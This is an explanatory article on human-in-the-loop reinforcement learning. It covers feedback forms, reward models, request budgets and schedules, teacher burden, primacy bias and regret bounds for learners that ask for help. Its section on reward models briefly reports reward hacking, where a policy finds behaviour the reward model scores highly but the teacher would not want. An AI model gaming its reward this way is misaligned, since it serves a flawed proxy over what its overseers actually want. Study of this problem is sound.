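# Human feedback over the course of reinforcement learning: whether early input matters most, and how to schedule requests to the teacher

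## Teachers, learners and feedback budgets

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person (the teacher) helps the system (the learner), for instance by recommending actions, judging behaviour or taking over a robot's controls. A learner may practise for hundreds of thousands of steps, too many for any teacher to attend to, so designers must decide how much help to request and when. Many put most of the requests near the start of training. Whether they are right to do so depends on how the learner uses the help and how much time and effort the teacher spends giving it.

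### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step the learner observes its current situation (the state) and picks an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The policy is the learner's rule for picking actions. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole attempt, usually discounted so that a reward h steps from now is multiplied by γ^h, where γ is between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return if the learner takes that action and then follows its policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal definitions.

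A delivery cart in a warehouse reaches a junction. If it turns left, it arrives at a shelf, earns a reward of 1 and ends its trip. If it turns right and goes straight for two more steps, it reaches the packing table and earns 10. With γ = 0.9, the left turn has a Q-value of 1, and the right turn has a Q-value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, provided the cart then keeps going straight. But the cart has to learn these values. If all its estimates start at zero and it happens to turn left on the first trip, the estimate for left rises towards 1 while the estimate for right stays at 0. A policy that always picks the higher estimate will then turn left on every later trip.

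The learner can escape this by exploring, which means occasionally taking an action that its estimates do not favour. If the cart chooses at random on one step in ten, it turns right on one trip in twenty. It has no estimates for the next two squares, so at each one it is equally likely to go straight on or turn back. About one trip in eighty therefore reaches the packing table without a detour, and in the simplest methods it takes several more such trips for the higher value to spread back to the junction. A bystander who called out "right, then straight on" would have made most of these trips unnecessary.

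### Forms of human input

The bystander gives action advice, telling the learner what to do in the present situation. This requires a teacher who knows the right action. Evaluative signals require less, since the teacher only has to call what the learner has just done good or bad, or give it a number. According to the survey, an early method named TAMER treats such a signal as a sample of the best policy's Q-value, while a later one, COACH, treats it as a judgment relative to the learner's current policy. On COACH's interpretation, praise for a right turn should fade once the cart turns right every time, so an old signal can become outdated in a way that it cannot under TAMER. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, a form between advice and evaluation in which the teacher picks from a short menu how the action should have differed.

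A teacher can give a preference label by picking the better of two clips of behaviour, or a rating by assigning one clip to a class, say from very bad to very good. Kaufmann and colleagues say that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency, though each comparison carries little information. In the user study of *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, 20 participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 preference labels. On one simulated running task, a preference label took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips looked so alike. But ratings can leave a model with little data on some classes. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), some of the eight raters put only one clip into certain classes.

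In a takeover, the teacher temporarily takes control from the learner. According to *BEE* (2026), methods differ mainly in when the teacher steps in and how the learner reuses the data. The teacher may watch and decide when to intervene, or the learner may request help when a risk estimate crosses a threshold. The learner can imitate the corrective actions, add them to its training experience, or treat the takeover as evidence that it had just been performing badly. An emergency stop is similar but gives the learner no better action to copy.

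The warehouse supplies the cart with rewards whether or not anyone helps, so a teacher there only shortens the search, and the cart can keep improving after the teacher leaves. People may be unable to write a suitable reward function for a household robot. Human judgements then define the goal, and if people stop giving them, the robot's goal stays fixed at whatever the earlier judgements captured.

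### From preference labels to a reward model

Teachers cannot score every step of a long training run. The usual solution is a reward model, a neural network that learns from human labels to score behaviour and so stands in for the missing reward function. To train it on preference labels, designers need a link between scores and choices, and most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the summed scores of clips A and B, the probability that the teacher prefers A is

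$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(B) - R(A)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the three steps of clip A at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, a total of 2, and those of clip B at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a total of 1. The predicted probability that the teacher picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. Training raises the predicted probability of the teacher's actual choices by minimising its negative logarithm. If the teacher picks A, this loss is 0.31; if the teacher picks B, it is 1.31. The adjustment to the scores is proportional to the prediction error, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a surprising answer leads to an adjustment almost three times as large as an expected one. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so clips with totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent.

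The formula allows for teachers who sometimes pick the worse clip. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of learning, uses programmed teachers, which are scripts that stand in for people, and multiplies the scores in the formula by a constant β. At β = 0 the script picks at random, at β = 3 it would pick clip A 95 per cent of the time, and as β grows without limit it always picks the clip with the higher true score. Other scripts skip pairs in which both clips are poor, call near-ties equal, or flip one answer in ten.

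Training then alternates between practice and feedback. The learner practises on the scores of the current reward model. At intervals, a feedback session draws pairs of clips from the learner's stored experience, the teacher labels them, and the designers' software refits the reward model before practice resumes. Christiano and colleagues brought this loop to deep neural networks in 2017. The clips come from the learner's own attempts, so labels from the first sessions mostly concern clumsy behaviour. Later the policy reaches situations that no label covers (distribution shift), and it may find behaviour there that the reward model scores highly but the teacher would not want (reward hacking).

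### Budgets and schedules

A request is one occasion when the learner asks the teacher for input. The feedback budget is the total number of requests over a training run, and the schedule is how those requests are spread over time. One of the budgets in *B-Pref* is 1,000 preference labels, collected in sessions of 100. When the learner is a simulated two-legged walker, a session takes place every 20,000 steps.

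A constant schedule spreads those 1,000 requests evenly over the ten sessions. A linearly decreasing schedule divides them in proportion to 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. These weights add up to 55, so the first session gets 10/55 of the budget, or about 182 requests.

| Session | Constant schedule | Running total | Linear decrease | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 182 | 182 |
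| 2 | 100 | 200 | 164 | 346 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 145 | 491 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 127 | 618 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 109 | 727 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 91 | 818 |
| 7 | 100 | 700 | 73 | 891 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 55 | 946 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 36 | 982 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 18 | 1,000 |

After three sessions, the constant schedule has used 300 requests and the decreasing one 491. In the extreme case, all 1,000 requests come in the first session, and the learner then trains without new human input.

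Schedules can also decrease nonlinearly. Lee and colleagues test one in which the number of requests is roughly proportional to T/(t + T), where t is the number of steps so far and T is the length of an episode (one attempt at the task). If the proportion were exact, requests would fall to half their initial level by t = T and to a tenth by t = 9T. In their runs, the first session was twice as large as under the constant schedule. They also test a schedule that starts at half the constant size and grows. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric decrease for a programmed assistant that helps to teach a robot arm. Away from the delicate parts of the task, the assistant acts in place of the learner with probability βⁱ in round i, for some β below 1 (unrelated to the β above).

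A fixed budget is harder to set for takeovers, in which a human operator takes control of the robot, because nobody knows beforehand how often the robot will fail. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) instructs the operator to control the robot fully for the first three to five episodes, then let it explore, and give another complete demonstration after five failures in a row. This schedule is front-loaded and has no fixed total, and according to the paper, operators cannot follow it strictly. A budget can also be a rate. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user set the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help, which was 1 per cent in the experiments, and suggests a higher share in training than after deployment.

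### Timing a total and cutting it

People often confuse the question of how to time a fixed number of requests with the question of whether fewer requests would be enough. Suppose a team compares 100 requests a session for ten sessions with a schedule of 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 10, and the two learners end up equally good. The second schedule matched the first with 550 requests instead of 1,000, but this doesn't show that its timing helped, since a constant 55 a session might have done just as well.

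A fair test of timing must give each schedule the same total number of labels and compare the learners after all the labels have been used. Halfway through the table above, the decreasing schedule has had 727 labels and the constant one 500, so if the first learner is better at that point, the 227 extra labels may be the only reason. That lead is useful to a team that needs a working robot early, but it isn't evidence that early labels help more than late ones.

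### What teaching costs

Equal totals of requests need not mean equal work. Teacher burden has several parts, and researchers measure it in at least these ways:

- the number of answers or pieces of advice given;
- the number of takeovers;
- the share of steps, or the minutes, under human control;
- the time spent watching, including time when the teacher does nothing;
- the cost of switching between other work and the robot;
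- the length of the period over which the teacher must stay available;
- mental effort, usually from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about demand, effort and frustration.

*I3L* (2026) reports takeover count, share of frames under human control and takeover duration separately, but many papers give a single figure. The intervention rate in *UniIntervene* (2026) is the number of human-controlled steps divided by all robot steps, and *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) converts takeover steps into minutes of human effort. Neither figure includes time spent watching, although in most such systems the operator remains responsible for monitoring the robot and deciding when to step in, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out. An operator who watches for an hour and steers for three minutes of it has an intervention rate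 of 5 per cent but is occupied for the whole hour. Amir and colleagues measured attention separately for this reason in their work on action advice. Zhang and colleagues cut the human's active operation nine- to tenfold, but a person still has to watch for failures.

Switching between robot and human control also adds to the teacher's burden. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines burden as L × C + D, where C is the number of switches, D the number of human actions, and L the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Each takeover involves two switches, so ten takeovers of two actions each give a burden of 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each give 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40, although the human performs 20 actions in both cases.

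A method can reduce the number of switches while increasing the number of human actions. When a robot folded fabric with human help available, an older method, SafeDAgger, needed 53 switches and 34 human actions over ten trials, while LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 actions. By the formula, LazyDAgger takes less of the teacher's time if a switch takes longer than 0.28 of an action, which is nearly always the case. The advantage is less clear in the peg-insertion experiment of *ThriftyDAgger*, where that method took 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions per episode in training, against 3.89 and 19.8 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger saves time there only if getting into and out of control takes the teacher longer than about eight actions. These methods use imitation learning, which copies the teacher and uses no reward, but the same calculation applies to reinforcement learning.

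None of these counts reliably tracks mental effort. In the same work, ten people supervised three simulated robots. They made 198 control actions on average when they had to watch all three robots and decide when to intervene, compared with 219.5 when LazyDAgger called them. Yet they reported more mental load and frustration when they had to keep watch, even though under LazyDAgger they also played a card-matching game between calls. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) studied ten adults with paralysis who were choosing how an assistive robot should behave. Free comments in speech or text took about two minutes longer than a questionnaire, but participants rated them as less demanding, mentally and physically.

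The number of answers is also a poor measure of how much time the teacher spends. Experts in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave 86.7 per cent more preferences in the same time when they used an interface for comparing whole groups of clips instead of pairs, and their error rate was slightly lower (10.8 per cent against 12.8). Some methods ask fewer questions by picking the pairs whose answers are hardest for the model to predict. These pairs tend to be the hardest for people too, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, so each answer may take longer.

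At the rate of 8.7 labels a minute reported in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, a teacher would need just under two hours to give 1,000 preference labels. The participants with paralysis managed only about 41 comparisons in 30 minutes, so they would need about twelve hours. At the faster pace, a constant schedule means ten sessions of between eleven and twelve minutes. The linearly decreasing schedule starts with a 21-minute session and ends with a two-minute one, but the teacher must still come back for the tenth session. If all the requests come first, the teacher has one long and probably tiring session, and has no more to attend.

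## Why early feedback might be worth more, and why it might not

The simplest way to use a feedback budget is early advising, which means asking for help at every step until the budget runs out. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019), in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the intuition behind this rule, that earlier states generally matter more for learning. Several claims can support that intuition: beginners make more mistakes, early lessons stay in use for longer, good early experience makes later learning easier, and less remains to be corrected as training goes on. All are plausible, but they hold only under certain conditions.

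### Beginners make more mistakes

Advice changes what a learner does only if the learner would otherwise have done something else. An untrained learner that picks at random among four actions, only one of which is right, is wrong three times out of four, so 100 pieces of advice change about 75 actions. Once the learner is right 95 per cent of the time, 100 pieces of advice given at random moments change about five actions, one-fifteenth as many.

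But the count treats all mistakes as equally serious. İlhan and colleagues also describe importance advising, which saves the budget for states where the choice matters. The importance of a state s is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\text{teacher}}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\text{teacher}}(s,a)$$

The teacher advises only when this gap exceeds a threshold. At the warehouse junction, where a right turn is worth 8.1 and a left turn 1, the importance is 7.1. On an open stretch of floor, where the worst choice delays the cart by one step, the values might be 8.1 and 7.3, so the importance is only 0.8. A beginner may make a mistake in both places, but a correction at the junction is worth almost nine times as much.

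The important states may also be ones that a beginner never reaches. A teacher can't correct how a robot pours from a cup until the robot can pick the cup up. Action advice partly solves this problem, because the teacher's choices can lead the learner to those states. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) point out in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that follows the teacher consistently from the start is more likely to meet critical states that it would take a long time to find alone. Preference labels can't do that, since they only compare clips of what the learner has already done.

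Early in training, those clips are often hard to judge. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, note that a learner acting at random visits few kinds of states and does nothing coherent. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues write that a teacher at this point "can not convey much meaningful information". *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* points out that if both clips are bad, a teacher comparing them can at best call them equal. A rating, by contrast, can record that both are bad. The paper's rating method starts with fine distinctions among poor attempts and merges them into a single low class when better behaviour appears.

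PEBBLE postpones the first request instead. The learner starts by practising without labels and is rewarded for novelty, measured as the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest of the states it has already visited. This drives it towards unfamiliar states, which makes the behaviour in the teacher's first session more varied. So even if a designer wants to front-load the budget, the best time for the first label may be some way into training.

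### Early lessons stay in use for longer

A lesson learned at step 1,000 of a 100,000-step run can improve 99,000 later decisions, but the same lesson at step 90,000 can improve only 10,000. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study a learner that must pay a fee to see its reward, and their central question is the long-term value of that information. Suppose one answer would move a learner to an option that yields 0.2 more reward per round. The answer is worth 20 with 100 rounds left and 1 with five rounds left. If the fee is 3, the learner should ask only while more than fifteen rounds remain. Real problems are much harder because the learner doesn't know in advance what an answer will reveal. Krueger and colleagues report that the exact value is intractable to compute even for multi-armed bandits, where the learner repeatedly chooses among options with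 unknown payoffs.

The sum also assumes that the teacher's answer stays correct. *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts* (2026) analyses a bandit problem in which a decision-maker experiments until a fixed date and must then commit to one option, just as the payoffs change. The option that was best during the experiment may not be best afterwards. The decision-maker knows that a shift is coming, but a teacher who gives all the labels on the first day usually can't foresee what the learner will be doing later.

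When people train a language model with a reward model, the training itself causes the shift, because people usually compare only replies written by the initial model and further training then changes the replies. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why more labels of the same kind may not help. A reward model generally can't match human judgement everywhere, so fitting it means finding the version with the smallest error on the replies in the data. That version is usually not the best one for the new replies. Extra labels on old replies only bring the reward model closer to that version, so even an unlimited supply may not produce the best policy. The argument doesn't apply to a reward model that could match human judgement exactly, since with unlimited labels it would be right about the new replies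 too.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied which parts of a learner's behaviour get labelled. In their simplest task, the learner moves around a ten-by-ten square towards a goal. Two common ways of choosing clips for the teacher are to pick at random from the learner's history and to pick those on which several reward models disagree most. Both mostly chose clips from outside the region that the current policy visited. Such labels can improve the reward model overall while doing little for the learner's next steps. The learner did much better when the clips came only from recent behaviour. On simulated walking and running tasks, drawing a fifth or half of the clips from the whole history instead made the results worse. A label can therefore be out of date as soon as the teacher gives it. And a designer who uses up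 all the requests early can't get labels on recent behaviour later, however carefully the software selects clips.

Old labels can still be partly recycled. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model with a weight on each labelled pair of replies A and B:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

Here π is the probability that the current or the original model writes the reply. If A has become three times as likely and B half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. If both have become ten times rarer, it gets a weight of 0.01. This weighting improved the final policy on summarisation and chatbot tasks without any new labels. But the existing labels become less useful as the policy moves away from the original model. The upper bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the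 square root of the number of labels, so if the largest weight triples, keeping the same bound takes about nine times as many labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another remedy, which keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest replies during training.

### Good early experience helps later learning

A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, learns by moving each estimate towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus the network's own discounted estimate of the value of the best action in the next state, so the targets move whenever the network's estimates change. İlhan and colleagues (2021) argue that good experience containing rewards makes these targets more stable early on, and that early samples therefore have far more impact than later ones.

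If someone guides the warehouse cart to the packing table on its first trip, the cart can store and replay that trip until its estimates settle near the true values. Without guidance, the cart may spend many trips adjusting its estimates towards guesses that contain no information about the table. A better policy also collects better data, which improves the policy further.

The same loop can also make a learner worse. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes learners that fitted their first experiences too closely, performed badly, and so collected poor data that made recovery harder. The paper borrows the term primacy bias from psychology, where it means people's tendency to give too much weight to what they learn first.

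In Nikishin and colleagues' most extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, and the learner updated its networks on them 100,000 times before normal training resumed. The learner had still not recovered after almost a million more data points. In a second test, with nine updates per step, the learner also performed poorly. But a fresh network trained on that learner's stored experience improved quickly, so the data were good enough and the old network had failed to learn from them.

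Their remedy was to reset part or all of the network at intervals and keep the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one algorithm's average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, from 501 to 656. Resets helped most when the learner made many updates per step, and more than doubled performance at 32 updates per step. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) also describes the bias as particularly harmful when learners reuse old data heavily.

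This seems to favour early feedback, since a learner that relies too heavily on its first experiences needs good ones. But such a learner would also respond badly to late corrections, and it might rely just as heavily on early labels that were wrong or that covered only clumsy behaviour. Both inferences go beyond the experiments, which had a fixed reward and no human teacher.

Later work cast doubt on whether the early data were the real problem. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the extreme test on a simpler task, with 1,000 data points and between 25,000 and 100,000 updates. The estimated Q-values grew enormously, even for actions that were in the data. A learner that had merely memorised its early data would have got those values right. Many runs still learned, but later, and some got stuck. When Hussing and colleagues rescaled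 the network's internal features to a fixed length, the learner began to improve at once. They also saw values explode at arbitrary points in ordinary training with many updates per step. So at least part of what looked like attachment to early data was a numerical failure that can happen at any time and can be prevented by a small change to the network. *AltNet* (2025) treats primacy bias as one aspect of plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn new things, and says the precise cause is unknown.

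The bias can also arise outside the learner. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (Qiao, Lyu and Li, 2023) studied learners that practise inside a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond. Resetting the learner made its performance worse. Updating the world model five or ten times as often as usual also hurt performance, though the learner benefited from more frequent updates, up to 40 per step. Resetting part of the world model at intervals improved results on three of four simulated tasks. Like a world model, a reward model learns from limited data and then shapes everything the learner does. If it has the same weakness, software that keeps fine-tuning the reward model from the first session may make poor use of later labels, and refitting from scratch may be safer. Qiao and colleagues did not test reward models, so this is only an analogy.

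The size of the network matters too. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained some image classifiers first on pictures with random labels, then mainly on correct ones. Small networks never caught up with equally small ones that had started on correct labels. The gap narrowed sharply in larger networks and almost disappeared in the largest. Language models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish also ended up worse at predicting English than models that had started with English. This gap persisted in models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but the larger models in this experiment also had more data to learn. Using English text for 30 per cent of the updates from the beginning reduced the damage.

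A feedback schedule could copy this by including a few early labels on behaviour the designers expect later, perhaps using clips from a robot that is already competent. This would also help with critical situations that beginners don't reach, but none of the experiments tested it with human feedback.

In language models, much of the early experience comes before reinforcement learning starts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied its effect using automatically checked answers in place of a teacher. In a small-scale version, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from data in which the rarest digit appeared about a sixteenth as often as the most common, then continued with reinforcement learning. When they made the initial data more lopsided, the network took longer to learn the rare digits. Concentrating training on rare digits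 helped at first, but eventually the network forgot the common ones. If human feedback works similarly, a teacher who leaves the hard cases until the end may leave too little training time for the model to learn them, and one who then labels only those cases may undo earlier progress.

### Less remains to be improved

The last argument for early feedback is that a correct answer is worth less once the learner mostly knows it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, base COACH on the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of what the learner currently does in that state. If the cart turns right half the time, the average at the junction is 4.55, and the advantage of turning right is 8.1 − 4.55 = 3.55. When it turns right nine times in ten, the advantage is 0.71, and when it always does so, the advantage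 is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes human trainers as behaving much like this, praising behaviour less as it becomes routine. Theorists have also used the idea to prove results about how fast the number of requests to the teacher can fall.

But the same formula shows why a teacher may have to give feedback on the same action again later. Suppose the junction has a third exit, straight ahead, worth 4. For a cart that nearly always turns left, going straight has an advantage of about +3 and deserves praise. Once the cart nearly always turns right, going straight has an advantage of about −4.1 and deserves criticism. The teacher's goal has not changed, but the earlier praise is now misleading if the learner takes it to mean that going straight is always good.

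MacGlashan and colleagues found that people do give feedback in this way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog behaved badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the group, and then passably in the third round for everyone. Participants judged each step on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third round, the average was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. Participants rated the same step positively or negatively depending on the dog's earlier behaviour, so an evaluative label can become outdated even if the learner returns to the same state.

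Some errors can stay large even as the average error shrinks. A learner that is right 95 per cent of the time may make its remaining mistakes in the few states where the importance gap is large. Progress can also open up new states in which the learner has had no feedback. For example, a robot that has learned to walk can start to run before anyone has taught it how to stop.

### A toy model of stale labels

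Whether early feedback is worth more depends largely on how fast labels lose their relevance. The following model was made up for this reference to illustrate this, and does not describe any real system. Training has ten stages, and the teacher can give 100 labels in total. The loss in each stage is 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of labels that are still relevant, so it falls from 1 with no relevant labels to 0.1 with nine. The total loss is the sum over all ten stages.

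If labels never go stale, giving all 100 at the start makes the loss 1/101 in every stage, a total of about 0.10. A constant schedule has 10 labels in the first stage, 20 in the second and so on, for a total of about 0.28. Both schedules end with 100 relevant labels, but the first has all of them available from the first stage.

Now suppose that half of the stored labels lose relevance between one stage and the next. Under the all-at-once schedule, N falls from 100 to 50, then to 25, and by the tenth stage to 0.2. This schedule still has the lower loss in each of the first three stages, but its loss in the last stage alone is 0.84 and its total is about 3.03. The constant schedule approaches 20 relevant labels and stays there, so its total is about 0.55.

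A mixture does slightly better, with a total loss of about 0.52. The teacher gives 18.2 labels in the first stage and 9.1 in each later one, so the new labels exactly replace those that have gone stale and N stays at 18.2 throughout. The table also includes a schedule that decreases linearly from 18.2 labels to 1.8, and a case in which only a fifth of the labels go stale between stages.

| Schedule | No labels go stale | A fifth go stale | Half go stale |
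|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at the start | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.03 |
| Linear decrease | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 18.2 first, then 9.1 per stage | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Constant, 10 per stage | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The schedule with the lowest loss differs between columns. The linear decrease does best when labels go stale slowly, but when they go stale fast it does slightly worse than the constant schedule because it has too few new labels at the end. In that case, a large first batch followed by a steady, lower number of labels beats both extremes, although its lead over the constant schedule is small. The best possible schedule for fast staleness gives 19.3 labels in the first stage, 9.6 in each of the next eight and 3.7 in the last, for a total loss of 0.51. The number drops in the last stage because there are no later stages in which to use those labels.

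The model leaves out most of what makes teaching difficult. All fresh labels are equally informative, even though two bad clips can be hard to judge, and all states are equally important. The learner gains nothing from its own practice, never loses its ability to learn, and always gets correct answers. The model also omits the teacher's time and effort.

The best schedule also depends on how success is measured. Adding up the loss over ten stages makes sense if the learner is doing useful work throughout, but many designers care only about the final policy. If only the last stage counted and labels went stale, the best schedule in the model would be to save all 100 labels for that stage. That makes no sense for a learner that depends on labels to make progress, since without earlier ones it would have no competent behaviour for the teacher to judge. The model produces this result because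 it assumes that the rate at which labels go stale doesn't depend on the labels themselves. In real training, labels go stale because the policy changes, and it changes partly because of the labels. If the policy changes fastest at the beginning, the earliest labels may lose their relevance soonest, while labels collected later, when it changes more slowly, may last.

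## Proofs about how fast requests can fall

The toy model compared schedules that a designer fixes in advance. Theorists have mostly studied learners that decide at each step whether to ask, and have proved how rarely such a learner can ask and still do nearly as well as its teacher, whom they call a mentor, advisor or expert. In most of this work, the teacher answers a request by choosing the action for that one step.

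### Regret

Regret is the reward a reference policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. The reference is the best possible policy in some papers and the teacher's policy in others. At the warehouse junction, each wrong turn reduces the cart's reward by 7.1. If the cart makes 100 wrong turns in its first 1,000 trips and another 100 in the next 9,000, its regret doubles from 710 to 1,420, but its regret per trip falls from 0.71 to 0.14. Regret is sublinear if this average tends to zero as runs get longer, and requests are sublinear if the share of steps on which the learner asks the teacher also tends to zero.

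Sublinear regret is a weak guarantee when one mistake can be fatal, because it allows any number of costly mistakes as long as they become rare. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore use a stricter measure. The payoff of an action is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, provided none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run. Regret over T steps is the teacher's probability minus the learner's:

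$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here x is the situation, y the learner's action, π^m the teacher's policy and μ the payoff. Suppose the run has 100,000 steps, and the risk per step is one in a million for the teacher and one in 100,000 for the learner. The teacher has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the run and the learner has a 37 per cent chance, so the regret is 0.54. Plaut and colleagues want this total regret, not just the average per step, to tend to zero as runs get longer.

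The learner never sees the payoffs, since in real life people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the teacher's answers, so it needs a way to apply them to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that the teacher's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Specifically, they assume that the loss from reusing the action is at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.

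### When a learner has to keep asking

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, a learner whose requests grow sublinearly has worst-case regret that tends to 1 in the general case. This means that, in the worst case, the learner is almost sure to cause a catastrophe that the teacher could avoid with certainty.

The proof constructs a world whose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a separate coin toss decides which. The other action carries a small risk, greatest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. Because the coin tosses are separate, the teacher's answer in one section reveals nothing about which action is safe in any other.

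Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a request, and in those the learner can only guess, so it will be wrong in about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000, so the learner's chance of surviving the run is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000. The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the learner would survive with a probability of at least 61 per cent, and with only 1,000 sections it could ask in every one.

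This world is difficult because the teacher's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Learning theorists measure the complexity of a class of policies by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations in which policies from the class can produce every combination of two actions. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c", with any value of c, has dimension 1. Either action is possible at a single distance, depending on c, but no value of c leads to braking at the longer of two distances and driving on at the shorter. For the policies possible in the world of 10,000 coin tosses, the dimension is 10,000, and it grows with the length of the run.

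### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of steps with a request can tend to zero when the teacher's policy comes from a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Either of two conditions is sufficient. The first is that the class has finite VC dimension and the situations do not cluster too tightly. The second is that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement but allows an adversary to choose the situations.

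Their learner keeps a finite list of candidate policies, each with a weight. A robot deciding whether to brake, for example, draws a policy from the list at each step, with higher-weight policies more likely to be drawn. The policy proposes an action, say braking, and the robot looks for the most similar stored situation in which the teacher braked. If that situation differs from the current one by more than a set threshold, the robot asks the teacher, does what the teacher says and stores the answer. Otherwise it brakes. The stored answer must match the proposed action, because knowing that the teacher drove on in a similar situation does not show that braking is safe.

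The robot also asks at random with a small fixed probability and then lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. These random requests limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the loss from each mistake to L times the threshold.

For situations described by n numbers, the bounds are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = O\!\left(\tfrac{dL}{\sigma}\, T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}} \log T\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_T] = O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}} \left(\tfrac{d}{\sigma} \log T + D^n\right)\right)$$

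where Q is the number of requests, d the dimension of the policy class, D the greatest distance between any two situations in the run, and σ a measure of how evenly situations are spread. The O means "up to a constant factor".

With one number, such as the distance to an obstacle, and a million steps, the main terms give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 requests, or one step in ten. Reducing that share to one in a hundred would take a run a million times as long. The main terms also leave out other factors, including the logarithm of a million, which is about 14 and alone pushes the bound on requests above the number of steps. The theorem proves that the share of requests eventually falls, but a designer can't use it to work out how many requests to plan for.

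It also does not describe a decreasing schedule within a run. The designer sets the threshold and the probability of random requests based on the planned length of the run, and neither changes afterwards. In the example, the robot asks at random in 10 per cent of steps throughout the run. The distance check adds on the order of 10,000 requests, which probably come early if the robot soon meets most kinds of situation. So most requests come at a constant rate, and the share of steps with a request falls only because designers of longer runs choose a lower probability.

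The assumption about similar situations is also essential. If any departure from the teacher's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues show that it can't, even when the policy class is simple and the situations are well spread.

### Environments with no way back

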